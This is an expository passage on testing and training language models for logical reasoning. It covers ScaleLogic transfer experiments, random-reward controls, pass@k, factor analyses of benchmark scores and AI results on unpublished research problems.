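Chance can also make scores misleading. On the few yes/no questions without context, Llama 3.3 scored 19% with the original spelling and 49% with the new spellings. Guessing can explain this rise, but memory can't, because the new spellings make the language unrecognisable.

New problems guard well against memorised answers, as long as nobody published them before the model's training ended. Changing a familiar problem so that its answer also changes can reveal memorised templates, as the unpuzzles did. UNED NLP's *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, a summary of a 2026 paper by Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, reports that models trained for reasoning lost substantially less accuracy than others in similar tests with multiple-choice questions. A model's size did not reliably predict how much accuracy it lost.

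None of these methods can detect whether a model has practiced on puzzles from the same generator as the test. A model trained on 20,000 knights-and-knaves puzzles passes every check on a new one, because the new puzzle is unpublished, has no stored answer and can't be solved without its statements. To find out how narrow the model's skill is, researchers have to know what it trained on or change something the generator always keeps the same, for example by adding a third kind of islander who alternates between telling the truth and lying.

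### Practice as a way of learning logic

People learn logic from examples too. Students in an introductory course work through dozens of exercises before taking an exam with new ones of the same kinds, and no one takes that practice to mean that students who do well can't reason. By the same standard, a model that has practised constructing countermodels and then constructs a correct one for a new argument has solved a logical problem, wherever it learned the method. Even the shortcut about Ava is a valid inference, so someone who uses it is reasoning correctly.

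This is a good reply to anyone who treats overlap as proof that a model only remembers, but it is weaker support for the claim that the model reasons in general. A teacher expects, from experience with other students, that a student who passes the exam will cope with the third kind of islander after a moment's thought. There is less reason to expect this of a model, partly because it has had far more practice. A model trained on 20,000 puzzles from one generator could learn a separate shortcut for many of the statements that the generator produces, while a student with a few dozen exercises has to find a method that covers them all.

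## Experiments that train models on logic problems

A gap between the scores of two finished models, such as o3 and GPT-4o, has several possible causes. Researchers can rule out most of them by training copies of one model in different ways and giving every copy the same tests. If two copies practise on the same problems, but researchers reward one for correct answers and the other only for layout, any large difference in their later scores must come from the reward. Because training is expensive, researchers mostly run such experiments on small open models.

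### How ScaleLogic builds a problem

ScaleLogic, the problem generator of Wang and colleagues, works backwards from a conclusion. For a proof of depth 2, it might produce these lines:

| Stage | Lines |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | Alice is wopet. |
| First level | If Alice is dranu and fimbo, then Alice is wopet. |
| Second level | If Alice is kelti, then Alice is dranu. If Alice is sorba, then Alice is fimbo. |
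| Facts | Alice is kelti. Alice is sorba. |

Each new premise introduces another invented word, so a conclusion such as "Alice is wopet" has only one proof, and removing any rule or fact breaks it. The generator builds four such proofs and breaks three of them, for example by changing "Alice is sorba" to "Alice is not sorba". It also adds a few irrelevant rules and shuffles the lines. Only one of the four conclusions still follows, so random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. Wang and colleagues used the solver Z3 to check 1,000 problems from each configuration and found no errors in the answer key.

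The problems vary in proof depth and in the logic they use. The simplest level has only "if–then" rules, and each further level adds one logical word. Adding "or" makes proofs harder. If every pet is a cat or a dog and Alice is a pet, it doesn't follow that she is a cat. The model has to rule out that she is a dog, or show that the same conclusion follows whether she is a cat or a dog.

For each level and depth, Wang and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with its thinking mode off. They counted the training steps *T* that the model needed to reach 90% accuracy on new problems. Over the depths they tried, the cost followed a power law:

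T = a × D^γ

D is the proof depth, a is a constant, and γ determines how fast the required compute grows with depth. When γ = 1, doubling the depth doubles the compute. The table gives γ for each level and the largest average gain, in percentage points, on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning.

| Logic | Example of the new kind of rule | γ | Cost of doubling the depth | Largest gain on other tests |
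|---|---|---|---|---|
| If–then | If Alice is a cat, she is a mammal. | 1.05 | × 2.1 | 2.61 |
| + "and" | If Alice has fur and is a vertebrate, she is a mammal. | 1.67 | × 3.2 | 2.57 |
| + "not" | If Alice is a mammal, she is not a bird. | 1.77 | × 3.4 | 4.53 |
| + "or" | If Alice is a pet, she is a cat or a dog. | 2.11 | × 4.3 | 6.79 |
| + "for all" | Anyone who is a cat is a mammal. | 2.60 | × 6.1 | 10.66 |

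Prompt length doesn't explain the pattern, although richer logic does make prompts longer. If–then problems of depth 96 had prompts of about 3,000 tokens and took 80 training steps, while problems of depth 8 at the richest level had prompts of 744 tokens and took 98 steps. Padding the if–then rules with empty phrases such as "and True" or "or False" also hardly changed the number of training steps.

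Models trained at the richest level on proofs up to 12 or 14 steps deep also did well on somewhat deeper proofs, but did no better than guessing at about three times the training depth. Wang and colleagues had raised the response limit to 32,768 tokens for this test so that truncation would not cause a drop in performance.

### What carried over to other tests

Qwen3-4B averaged 49.39% on the eight other tests before training and 60.05% after 414 training steps at the richest level. Its average score rose by about 12 points on the six mathematics tests and about 7 points on the two tests made up mainly of science questions. On AIME 2024, it solved an average of 6.5 of the 30 problems per attempt before training and 13 after.

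The model trained on the full logic also had the longest training run, so some of its advantage could come from the extra training. When Wang and colleagues compared models after roughly 100 steps each, the gain still rose from 2.32 points for if–then rules to 6.33 for the full logic.

An example from Wang and colleagues shows what may have carried over. The problem asks how many whole numbers k from −500 to 500 give the equation log(kx) = 2 log(x + 2) exactly one real solution. The equation reduces to a quadratic, and the untrained model looked only for values of k that give the quadratic a single root. It answered 2, and failed in all eight attempts. The trained model also considered the case where the quadratic has two roots, only one of which keeps both logarithms defined. This happens for all 500 negative values of k, and k = 8 brings the total to 501. The trained model got this right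 in seven of eight attempts. The logic problems reward looking for a neglected case in this way, but Wang and colleagues chose the example and don't say how often such behaviour made the difference.

### Rewards for format and random rewards

The same gain could in principle come from learning the required layout, since ScaleLogic gives no reward for an answer in the wrong layout. To test this, Wang and colleagues trained two more copies of the model on the same problems for the same 98 steps. They rewarded one copy for every response in the required layout, even if the answer was wrong, and rewarded the other at random. They trained a third copy by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate finished solutions, in this case proofs written by a program. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. BBH is a set of difficult tasks from BIG-Bench, and Wang and colleagues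 used its logical deduction problems with five and seven objects.

| Training | New ScaleLogic problems | Eight other tests | BBH logical deduction | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.35 | 49.39 | 84.55 | 64.70 |
| Reward for format only | 37.43 | 49.36 | 85.15 | 62.48 |
| Random reward | 32.17 | 48.06 | 84.02 | 61.52 |
| Reward for correct answers | 90.30 | 55.72 | 93.35 | 75.10 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 97.30 | 24.08 | 35.85 | 4.12 |

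Only the reward for correct answers raised scores on other tests by more than a point. The 10.4-point gain on ZebraLogic was measured on 500 puzzles, which gives a margin of error of at most about 6 points. The small losses under the other two rewards may therefore be chance. In training, the model had to put its answer between special tags, but on the mathematics and science tests it had to put it in a box, so practice with the tags can't have helped it directly. A learned answer format is therefore a poor explanation of this model's gain.

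The controls don't rule out an effect of response length. Under the reward for correct answers, the average response grew from about 1,700 tokens to 5,600, while under the other two rewards it shrank to 1,200 or less. Qwen3-4B's developers had also already trained it to reason at length in a thinking mode, which Wang and colleagues switched off. Training on logic problems may have restored that habit more than it taught a new skill. The habit is useful and did carry over, but Wang and colleagues don't report a score for the model before logic training with thinking on, which would show how much of the gain the habit explains.

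BBH and ZebraLogic are fairly similar to the ScaleLogic training problems. They use ordinary words and kinds of clue that ScaleLogic never produces, but like ScaleLogic they state all the facts in the prompt, require deduction by elimination and, in the version of ZebraLogic used here, offer a choice of answers. Gains on these tests are evidence of transfer between problem generators more than between subjects. The mathematics tests differ much more from the training problems, so gains there are better evidence that the models learned something general.

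A correct choice among four conclusions doesn't guarantee a sound argument, so Wang and colleagues also checked the reasoning in 1,768 correct responses. A program extracted about 50 statements from each response and tested whether they followed from the premises. Of these statements, 94.6% did, although the training had never rewarded intermediate steps. In 89.4% of the responses, the earlier statements were enough to establish the answer. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the check could reject valid arguments that used elimination.

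### Why supervised fine-tuning collapsed

The fine-tuned copy beat every other copy on new ScaleLogic problems but did far worse than the untrained model on every other test. Wang and colleagues attribute this to specialisation and the loss of general reasoning abilities. Answer format seems to have played a large part too. On GPQA-Diamond, a science test with four choices per question, the copy scored 9.22%, whereas a model that had only forgotten its science would still get about 25% by guessing. If the copy's readable answers were at least as accurate as guesses, at most about 37% of its responses contained one. Its score of 4.12% on ZebraLogic is also hard to explain except by answer format. The copy had learned to end every response in ScaleLogic's format, and it may have kept doing so when a question asked for a different one, much as the fine-tuned Llama model in *LogicSkills* did.

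The comparison also differs in more than the training method. The fine-tuned copy was trained at ten times the learning rate of the others, and it imitated terse proofs of about seven statements each, in a style quite unlike its own. The copies trained by reinforcement learning practised on responses they had written themselves. Fine-tuning on long, correct responses from the successful copy would have been a fairer test of whether skills learned by imitation can transfer. The result does show that a model can reach near-perfect accuracy on generated logic problems without any transfer to other tasks.

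### Other experiments on logic training

Wang and colleagues also trained the same model on 3-SAT problems from a generator other than ScaleLogic, and its average score on the eight tests rose by up to 4.76 points. The gain stopped growing once the problems reached 10 variables.

*Logic-RL* (2025) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning on knights-and-knaves puzzles. After training, the model considered an islander both as a knight and as a knave, summarised what it had established and rechecked all the statements. The paper emphasises that the training puzzles contained no examples of this behaviour. But *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) explains that the experiment started from a model that had already been instruction-tuned, and that part of the reward was for the layout of the model's output. The text used to train such a model before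 the puzzles surely includes people checking their work, so the puzzle training may have made an existing behaviour more frequent.

*SynLogic* reports a score 6 points above that of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on BBEH, a harder successor to BBH, but this comparison between two finished models has the usual drawbacks. In something closer to a controlled experiment, *SynLogic* also reports that mixing logic problems into training on mathematics and programming made that training more efficient and improved generalization. Wang and colleagues group *SynLogic* with Reasoning Gym and Enigmata, another collection of generated puzzles from 2025. They accept that these puzzle collections show the promise of puzzle training, but object that the collections give little control over the logic in a problem, so researchers can't tell which feature of the puzzles produces the transfer.

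The wording of the practice problems can also matter. In *Disentangling Logic*, Hua, Zhu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four older models, including GPT-3.5, on 1,280 logic problems. They used the same 256 logical templates to make abstract problems and problems about real-world subjects such as health and geography. Models trained on the abstract problems did well on abstract problems but much worse on the same logic in real-world wording, while models trained on the real-world problems did well on both. ScaleLogic's invented words are nearly as abstract, yet its training transferred to ordinary language. The most likely reason is the difference in training method, since Wang and colleagues' fine-tuned copy didn't transfer either, but ScaleLogic and *Disentangling Logic* also used models from different generations.

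### A large gain from a few updates

Jiang and Zhai tested transfer on a smaller scale, using ordering problems. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on problems that describe a line of people with some pairs of phrases, then tested it on problems that use other pairs, including "in front of" and "behind". The model answered yes or no immediately, so training couldn't help by lengthening its reasoning. The table shows its percentage accuracy on "in front of" and "behind" for lines of 4 to 1,024 people.

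| Training | Original problems | Rewritten problems | Same answer to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 53.3 | 57.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, six other relations | 56.4 | 55.0 | 56.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, 19 other relations | 81.2 | 75.1 | 73.3 |

Fine-tuning produced perfect scores on the relations in its training data but almost no improvement on the new relation. Reinforcement learning transferred much better to the new relation, and across twelve relations absent from its training, it raised accuracy on the original problems from 61.4% to 87.6%. The two methods used different data, so this comparison doesn't show which is better in general. On problems with 256 or more people, the trained model's answers to the two versions agreed less often than expected by chance, given its overall proportions of yes and no answers.

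Only 28 of the 600 training steps behind this gain changed the model. The algorithm compares four answers to the same prompt and produces no update if all four are right or all four are wrong, which happened on the other 572 steps. Jiang and Zhai also added a bonus of at most a quarter of a point for consistency across different wordings, but it had no effect because the algorithm subtracts the mean from the rewards and divides by their standard deviation. For example, if three of the four answers are right, a bonus of 0.06 changes the rewards from 1, 1, 1 and 0 to 1.06, 1.06, 1.06 and 0, but both sets become 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73 after this rescaling.

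Before training, the model could probably already work out many of the answers but failed to give them. Its 28 updates seem too few to have taught it to reason about order. On problems with up to 32 people, the untrained model answered "yes" to 96% of the original questions, although "yes" was correct for only half. Yet Jiang and Zhai could usually read the correct answer from its internal activity. After training, this internal signal influenced the model's answers much more strongly. With the invented directions "vorpward" and "morpward", accuracy on these shorter problems reached 90.5% for the original version but only 60.0% for the rewritten one, so the model still had trouble applying a rule it had just read.

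Training can also teach a model a shortcut that looks like mastery. Jiang and Zhai fine-tuned another copy of the model on data from their earlier generator, which listed the names in the order of the line. This copy scored at least 99% with up to 2,048 people. When they shuffled the list, it scored 62.3% on the original problems, about 5 points better than the untrained model.

### Proofs that become too long

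Reasoning before answering doesn't always help a model generalize beyond its training data. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) built a collection of more than 23 million statements of propositional logic with their proofs, and asked models whether each statement was true. They fine-tuned two versions of each model, one that answered immediately and one that wrote out a proof first. Both versions were trained on statements whose proofs were no longer than the median and tested on statements with longer proofs.

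The proof-writing versions usually did better on broad, shallow tasks, where the statements were varied and their proofs fairly short. They did worse on two narrow, deep sets. One contained only pigeonhole problems, whose proofs can be exponentially long. On that set, a 7-billion-parameter model that answered directly scored up to 50 points higher.

The reason for the reversal is only partly clear. The Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), a summary for general readers, says that long reasoning dilutes the information a model needs. That explanation comes from a mathematical analysis of a much simpler task, in which a one-layer network decides whether one symbol leads to another along a chain. In the language models themselves, Tong and colleagues found that the proof-writing versions gave fewer wrong verdicts overall, but often failed to finish on deep problems and so gave no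 verdict. A model that answers directly can't fail in that way, but it gives no proof and could have reached its verdicts by a shortcut that works for a narrow family of statements.

These models learned by imitating correct proofs that a program generated. Reasoning models develop their own style through reinforcement learning, and may learn to keep their reasoning short or to stop in time. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how o3 would do on the same statements. But it shows that training a model to write proofs can improve its deduction and still lower its score.

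### Random rewards in mathematics

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported a result that cast doubt on many training experiments. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems.

| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
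| Random | 21.4 |
| Layout only | 13.8 |

Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the model can't have learned any from them. Other model families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2, often gained nothing from training with random rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, the gains also largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer test.

Random rewards can change a model's behavior even though, on average, they should push the probability of each word up as often as down. *Spurious Rewards* attributes this to the training algorithm's limit on how much any probability can change in one round. With a limit of 20%, a word with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, whereas a word at 90% can't reach its limit, because 1.2 × 90% is more than 100%. The limit therefore cuts off increases for rare words more than for common ones, and the model does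 more of what it already tended to do. For Qwen2.5-Math, this included reasoning in the form of computer code. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that the share of responses that used code rose from about 65% to over 90%, and that accuracy rose with it.

The rival explanation is contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems during training. Given the first 60% of the text of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tests random rewards and inverted rewards, which favour wrong answers. Only correct rewards gave stable gains on a clean benchmark, as *Checking the Checkers* reports. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that spurious rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored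 answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites a technical report in which Qwen's developers acknowledge possible contamination from the MATH dataset, but it argues that random rewards mainly change how varied a model's responses are. The review lists the strength of the starting model as a third explanation, since some models outside the Qwen family also gain, and concludes that the question is open.

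Part of the gain may come from changes that a better prompt could also produce. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a later post on the same project, describes a prompt that raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4% over the default prompt, with no training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that anyone who claims better reasoning from reinforcement learning should at least beat what good prompting achieves. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), the training questions were strings of random tokens. An early version of OLMo 2 rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on a held-out test, provided that each string came with an instruction to solve the problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. The model can't have learned how to solve anything from these questions. It may have become more likely to reason step by step, to put its answer where the scorer looked,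 or both.

A gain on a mathematics test after logic training means little without a control. In ScaleLogic's controls, random rewards slightly lowered the average score. The controls used the same model, problems and algorithm as the successful run, so the effect that Shao and colleagues found can't explain ScaleLogic's gains. The lack of a sensible prompt didn't lower the starting score either, because Wang and colleagues asked every copy of the model to reason step by step.

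### New ability or greater reliability

Even a gain that depends on correct rewards could consist of doing more reliably what the model could already do occasionally. Researchers study this with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, a model solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 10%. After training, it solves the first in 90% and never solves the second.

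| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 20% | 45% |
| Pass@8 | 76% | 50% |

The trained model does better on a single attempt. But allowing eight attempts reveals that the untrained model can solve some problems that the trained model can no longer solve.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares trained models with their base models across several model families in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better when given few attempts per problem, but the base models did better when given many. The base models could already produce the solutions that the trained models wrote. The paper concludes that the base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve, while imitating a stronger model can add new ways of reasoning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning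 Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues instead that reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model if the problems come in a suitable order.

Wang and colleagues' detailed scores are relevant to the dispute but don't settle it. On the six mathematics tests, logic training raised pass@8 by 10.7 points on average, nearly as much as it raised single-attempt accuracy. On AIME 2024, the model solved 20 of the 30 problems within eight attempts after training, compared with 12 before. These results don't show the loss of range seen in the two-problem example, but pass@8 can also rise because a model becomes more reliable on problems it could already solve. If its chance of solving a hard problem in one attempt rises from 5% to 30%, pass@8 rises from 34% to 94%. Finding out whether the untrained model could eventually have solved the other eight AIME problems would require many more attempts per problem.

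Pass@8 fell on GPQA-Diamond from 76.26% to 72.22%. This is weak evidence of lost ability because the questions are multiple-choice. Eight random guesses among four options include the right one 90% of the time, so a model that settles on one answer can score lower than one that keeps guessing. The same problem affects most logic tests that ask for a verdict. Pass@8 would work better on tests that ask for countermodels or proofs, because a model is very unlikely to guess those correctly.

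Whether training adds an ability also depends on what counts as an ability. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024, so it gets substantial credit under pass@1,024. That success is useful only if something can identify the correct attempt. Training that raises the success rate to nine in ten makes the model much more reliable on the problem, even if it could already produce each step of the solution. Competence, in Millière and Rathkopf's sense of what a system can do under ideal conditions, may stay the same while performance improves greatly.

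### From small models to frontier models

Experiments on models of this size can show that practice on artificial logic problems can improve performance in mathematics, even without a familiar answer format. Wang and colleagues found a similar effect with Qwen3-8B, which gained 9.60 points on the eight tests. They also trained Ministral 3 3B, from another family, but report only how much training it needed, which again grew faster with richer logic. All their evidence of transfer therefore comes from Qwen models, which is a real weakness given the random-reward results.

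The experiments can't show how much of a frontier model's advantage has the same cause. Developers train frontier models on many subjects at once, with far more computation. A larger model may also have more unused ability for training to bring out, or less room to improve.

High scores on logic tests may reflect training on similar problems rather than general reasoning. Wang and colleagues compared the 4-billion-parameter model with six much larger models on ScaleLogic's richest level, using 30 problems at each depth. GPT-4o scored close to chance by depth 8. The small model still scored 40% at depth 28, twice the greatest depth it had trained on, and only one of the six matched it, a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters. This doesn't show that the small model reasons as well as the Qwen model in general, because it had trained on about 100,000 problems of this kind. Outsiders usually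 can't tell whether a commercial model with a similarly high score on a logic test has had such training too.

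## Mathematics and other formal tests

If training has improved a model's general reasoning, the model should also get better at contest mathematics, programming and research proofs. Outsiders can look for this pattern without seeing the training data, because developers and independent testers publish scores for hundreds of models on dozens of tests. To do this, outsiders need a way to predict a model's score on a logic test from its scores on other tests.

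### A one-factor model of test scores

Item response theory, which psychologists use to design and score exams, provides such a prediction. In a common version, each model has a single ability θ, and each test has a difficulty b and a discrimination a. The chance of a correct answer is a logistic function of a(θ − b):

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty, b, gets half the answers right. The discrimination, a, determines how steeply the score rises around that point. A test with high discrimination separates models of similar ability well, but only if their ability is close to b. The research organisation Epoch AI fits a logistic curve to each benchmark in its Capabilities Index, which places models on one scale of general capability.

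Suppose that researchers have already estimated a and b for four tests, and a new model takes all four. The numbers here are invented.

| Test | a | b | Model's score (%) | Predicted if θ = 1 (%) | Predicted if θ = 2.46 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 1 | 52 | 50 | 81 |
| Science | 1 | 0 | 71 | 73 | 92 |
| Programming | 2 | 1.5 | 28 | 27 | 87 |
| Logic | 1.5 | 1 | 90 | 50 | 90 |

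The mathematics, science and programming scores all fit an ability of about 1, which predicts 50% on logic. The model scored 90%, so its residual (the actual score minus the predicted one) is 40 points. An ability of 2.46 would explain the logic score, but a model with that ability should have scored far higher on the other tests than this one did.

Whatever raised the logic score evidently did little to raise the others. Training on problems from the same generator could explain this, as could a format effect specific to the logic test, such as an answer extractor that happens to suit how this model states its answers. A real strength in deduction that the other tests hardly require would produce the same residual, so researchers would still have to change the wording, structure or answer format to find the cause.

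A small residual is also ambiguous. If a model learns to put every answer in a box, it will score higher on every test that extracts boxed answers, and its estimated ability will rise even though its reasoning hasn't changed.

Real scores contain mismatches like the one in the example. Arkoudas and Batzoglou compare ProofGrid's short proofs with MATH-500, the set of competition-style problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek 3.1 scored 91% and 91.5% on MATH-500, but 94% and 49% on the proofs. If the two tests had equally steep curves, Gemini's lead on the proofs would imply a MATH-500 score above 99%. DeepSeek may have had more training on contest mathematics than on formal proofs. Alternatively, MATH-500 may be too easy to separate strong models, especially if a few wrong answer keys or extraction errors keep all of them below 100%. Either explanation could also apply to the contrast between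 o4-mini's contest results and its proofs.

### Common factors in published scores

Researchers can check whether one ability is enough to explain the scores of many models. They use factor analysis, or the related method of principal component analysis, to find a few weighted sums of the scores that account for most of the differences between models. According to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the largest component explains 40% to 60% of the variance in tests of people. It usually explains more in tests of language models.

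Other recent analyses include *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, and Kearns's 2026 thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. The table shows how much variance the main factor explained in each.

| Analysis | Scores analysed | Main factor's share |
|---|---|---|
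| Krakauer | 19 models on 5 benchmarks | 90% of variance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models on 10 benchmarks | 75% of variance |
| Epoch AI | Models with at least 8 benchmark scores | About half of variance |
| Kearns | Open models on 19 BBH tasks | 72% of common variance |

Common variance excludes anything specific to a single test, so the last percentage isn't directly comparable with the others. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) reports that two factors explained more than 90% of the variance in its most complete sets of scores. Its method predicted missing scores with a median error of 4.6 points, so a residual of 40 points, as in the invented example, would be unusual.

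Some of these analyses separate reasoning tests from other tests, but they divide them differently. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) identifies eight factors, one of which is graduate-level reasoning. Krakauer's second component, which explains only 7% of the variance, separates difficult mathematics and science from school arithmetic and programming. Epoch AI's second component gives positive weight to agentic tasks, in which a model carries out work over many steps, and negative weight to vision and advanced mathematics. Claude models scored highest on this component, but it was barely distinguishable from noise.

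Krakauer also reports that the main component's share fell from 92% to 64% when reasoning models arrived. This is weak evidence that reasoning had become a separate skill, because the 64% comes from only four models on four benchmarks. Krakauer accepts that this is too few to confirm a second factor. With so few models, even four unrelated tests would give a largest component with a share of roughly 60% on average.

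A much larger analysis by Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), *AI Cartography*, used answers from more than 4,000 open models to six benchmarks. Many of these models were variants of the same few base models, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests. The researchers extended the one-factor formula by giving each benchmark k a factor of its own:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a₀θ₀ + a_kθ_k − b)))

Here θ₀ is a model's general ability, and θ_k is whatever else its answers to that benchmark have in common. If a model consistently did better or worse on one test than its general ability predicts, the difference would appear in θ_k.

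Models with a chat template, which usually indicates training to follow instructions, scored higher on the factor specific to an instruction-following test. They scored lower on the factor specific to MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories such as murder mysteries, although that result was less stable. Hardy and colleagues suggest that training a model to follow instructions may slightly impair this looser kind of reasoning; if so, a model could get better at handling formats without getting better at reasoning.

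### Four logic tasks compared

Kearns's analysis is the most relevant to formal deduction because BBH contains several logic tasks. For each of the 19 tasks, Kearns estimated models' abilities from the other 18. Kearns then fitted the relationship between those abilities and models' scores on the task, using the weakest 80% of models, and used it to predict the scores of the strongest 20%. The table gives the mean squared error of these predictions for four logic tasks, on the scale of a(θ − b).

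| Task | What the model has to do | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction | Put objects in order using clues | 0.10 |
| Boolean expressions | Work out the value of a formula such as "not (true and false)" | 0.21 |
| Formal fallacies | Decide whether an argument is valid | 0.86 |
| Web of lies | Follow a chain of people who either lie or tell the truth | 4.84 |

The average over all 19 tasks was 1.16. The square root of 4.84 is 2.2, which is the distance on this scale between scores of 50% and 90%. Scores on other tasks predicted scores on logical deduction very closely but hardly predicted scores on web of lies. Model size also explained less of the variation on web of lies than on any other task.

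Web of lies resembles knights-and-knaves puzzles, a common type of training problem, so the predictions could be poor because some models practiced such puzzles more than others. The yes/no answer format could also explain them, because if most of the weaker models were guessing, their scores would be of little use for predicting the stronger models' scores. In any case, "logic" is too broad a label for predicting a score, since a gain on ordering puzzles may come with gains on many other tasks, while a gain on a puzzle about liars may not.

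### Why rising scores correlate

Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. These correlations seem to support an ability shared across tests, though scores that all rise over time will correlate even without one.

Suppose that four yearly generations of models average 30%, 45%, 60% and 75% on both a logic test and a mathematics test. Developers raised the two scores by entirely separate work, and within each generation a model's logic score says nothing about its mathematics score. If scores vary within a generation with a standard deviation of 5 points, the variance between generations is 281 and the variance within them is 25. The correlation across all the models is then

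r = 281 / (281 + 25) = 0.92

The correlation is zero among models from any one year. Epoch AI says its own figures are limited because benchmarks that cover models from many years tend to show higher correlations.

Krakauer found that models' scores on the main component rose steadily with release date. *One Capability or Many* (2026), an analysis of 421 configurations of frontier models, uses release date in place of model size because developers don't publish most of these models' sizes. Model size has a similar effect where it is known. Kearns found that the average correlation between BBH tasks dropped from 0.64 to 0.48 after removing the part of each score that size predicted.

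A substantial correlation therefore remains, and adjusting for release date may remove too much. If models' general reasoning has improved year by year, the adjustment would remove some of that improvement along with the coincidental part of the trend. Comparing models released at about the same time avoids the long trend but leaves fewer models and a narrower range of scores.

Even a correlation that survives these checks has two possible explanations, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, one underlying ability determines how well models do on tasks that look unrelated. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one, so a company with a larger budget does better on everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the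 contingent case, because Anthropic concentrated on programming and agentic work and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result.

### Solved research problems

Research mathematics offers a different kind of evidence, because the proof of a new theorem can be a long deduction that did not come from a problem generator and is not in any answer key.

In October 2026, OpenAI released solutions or progress on 372 of the roughly 4,000 research problems (about 9%) that it had given to an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% of the 372 were full solutions, or about 6% of all the problems attempted, and another 27% covered special cases. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result took between 1 and 20 million tokens.

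42% of the results came with complete proofs in Lean, a formal language for mathematics. Lean's checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from what came before, so a lucky guess or a lenient extractor can't produce a pass. Of the 372 results, 78 were counterexamples to general claims. A counterexample disproves a conjecture, much as a countermodel shows that an argument in *LogicSkills* is invalid, but nobody had previously known whether counterexamples to these claims existed.

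The checker deals only with the formal statement, so a mathematician has to confirm that it expresses the original problem, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted for ten earlier Lean-checked results from OpenAI. Logic tests need the same check, because a formula that doesn't match its English sentence can make a correct answer look wrong.

Researchers also have to rule out the possibility that a model found an existing solution instead of deducing its own. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found published solutions that the person who maintains the list of problems didn't know about, and Weil deleted the post. Finding those papers was useful, but it didn't show that the model had deduced anything new.

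### First Proof

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, uses problems that its contributors have solved but not published, to keep AI systems from retrieving existing solutions. The Harvard Mathematics Department reports that AI systems collectively solved at least six of the ten problems in the first batch, in February 2026. But the organisers had trouble checking some solutions and couldn't always tell how much people had helped the systems.

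Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues ran the second batch themselves (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). They chose ten problems with human proofs of at most eight pages. They first tried the candidates on several available models, none of which solved any of the final ten. They discarded one candidate because it reduced immediately to a published result, and another because a model found a paper that quickly gave the answer. This selection made the test harder than a random sample of short research problems.

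About 30 experts graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. The organisers told them to pass any comprehensible and correct proof, however badly written, which limited the influence of format. For seven of the ten problems, at least one of the four systems produced a passing proof. The best system, ProofCouncil, solved six or seven problems and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved four or five, depending on how one treats borderline cases (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*).

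The individual problems help distinguish broad transfer from skill on problems close to the training data. One was a variant of a question about paper Möbius bands, which are strips joined end to end with a half twist. Richard Schwartz had proved that a smooth band must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide, and the new problem asked for a similar result about surfaces made of flat triangles. Schwartz expected that a good graduate student who knew the published proof could adapt it fairly quickly, but someone who didn't might need years. Three systems solved the problem, all by adapting Schwartz's proof. Several solutions borrowed its wording and labels without citing it.

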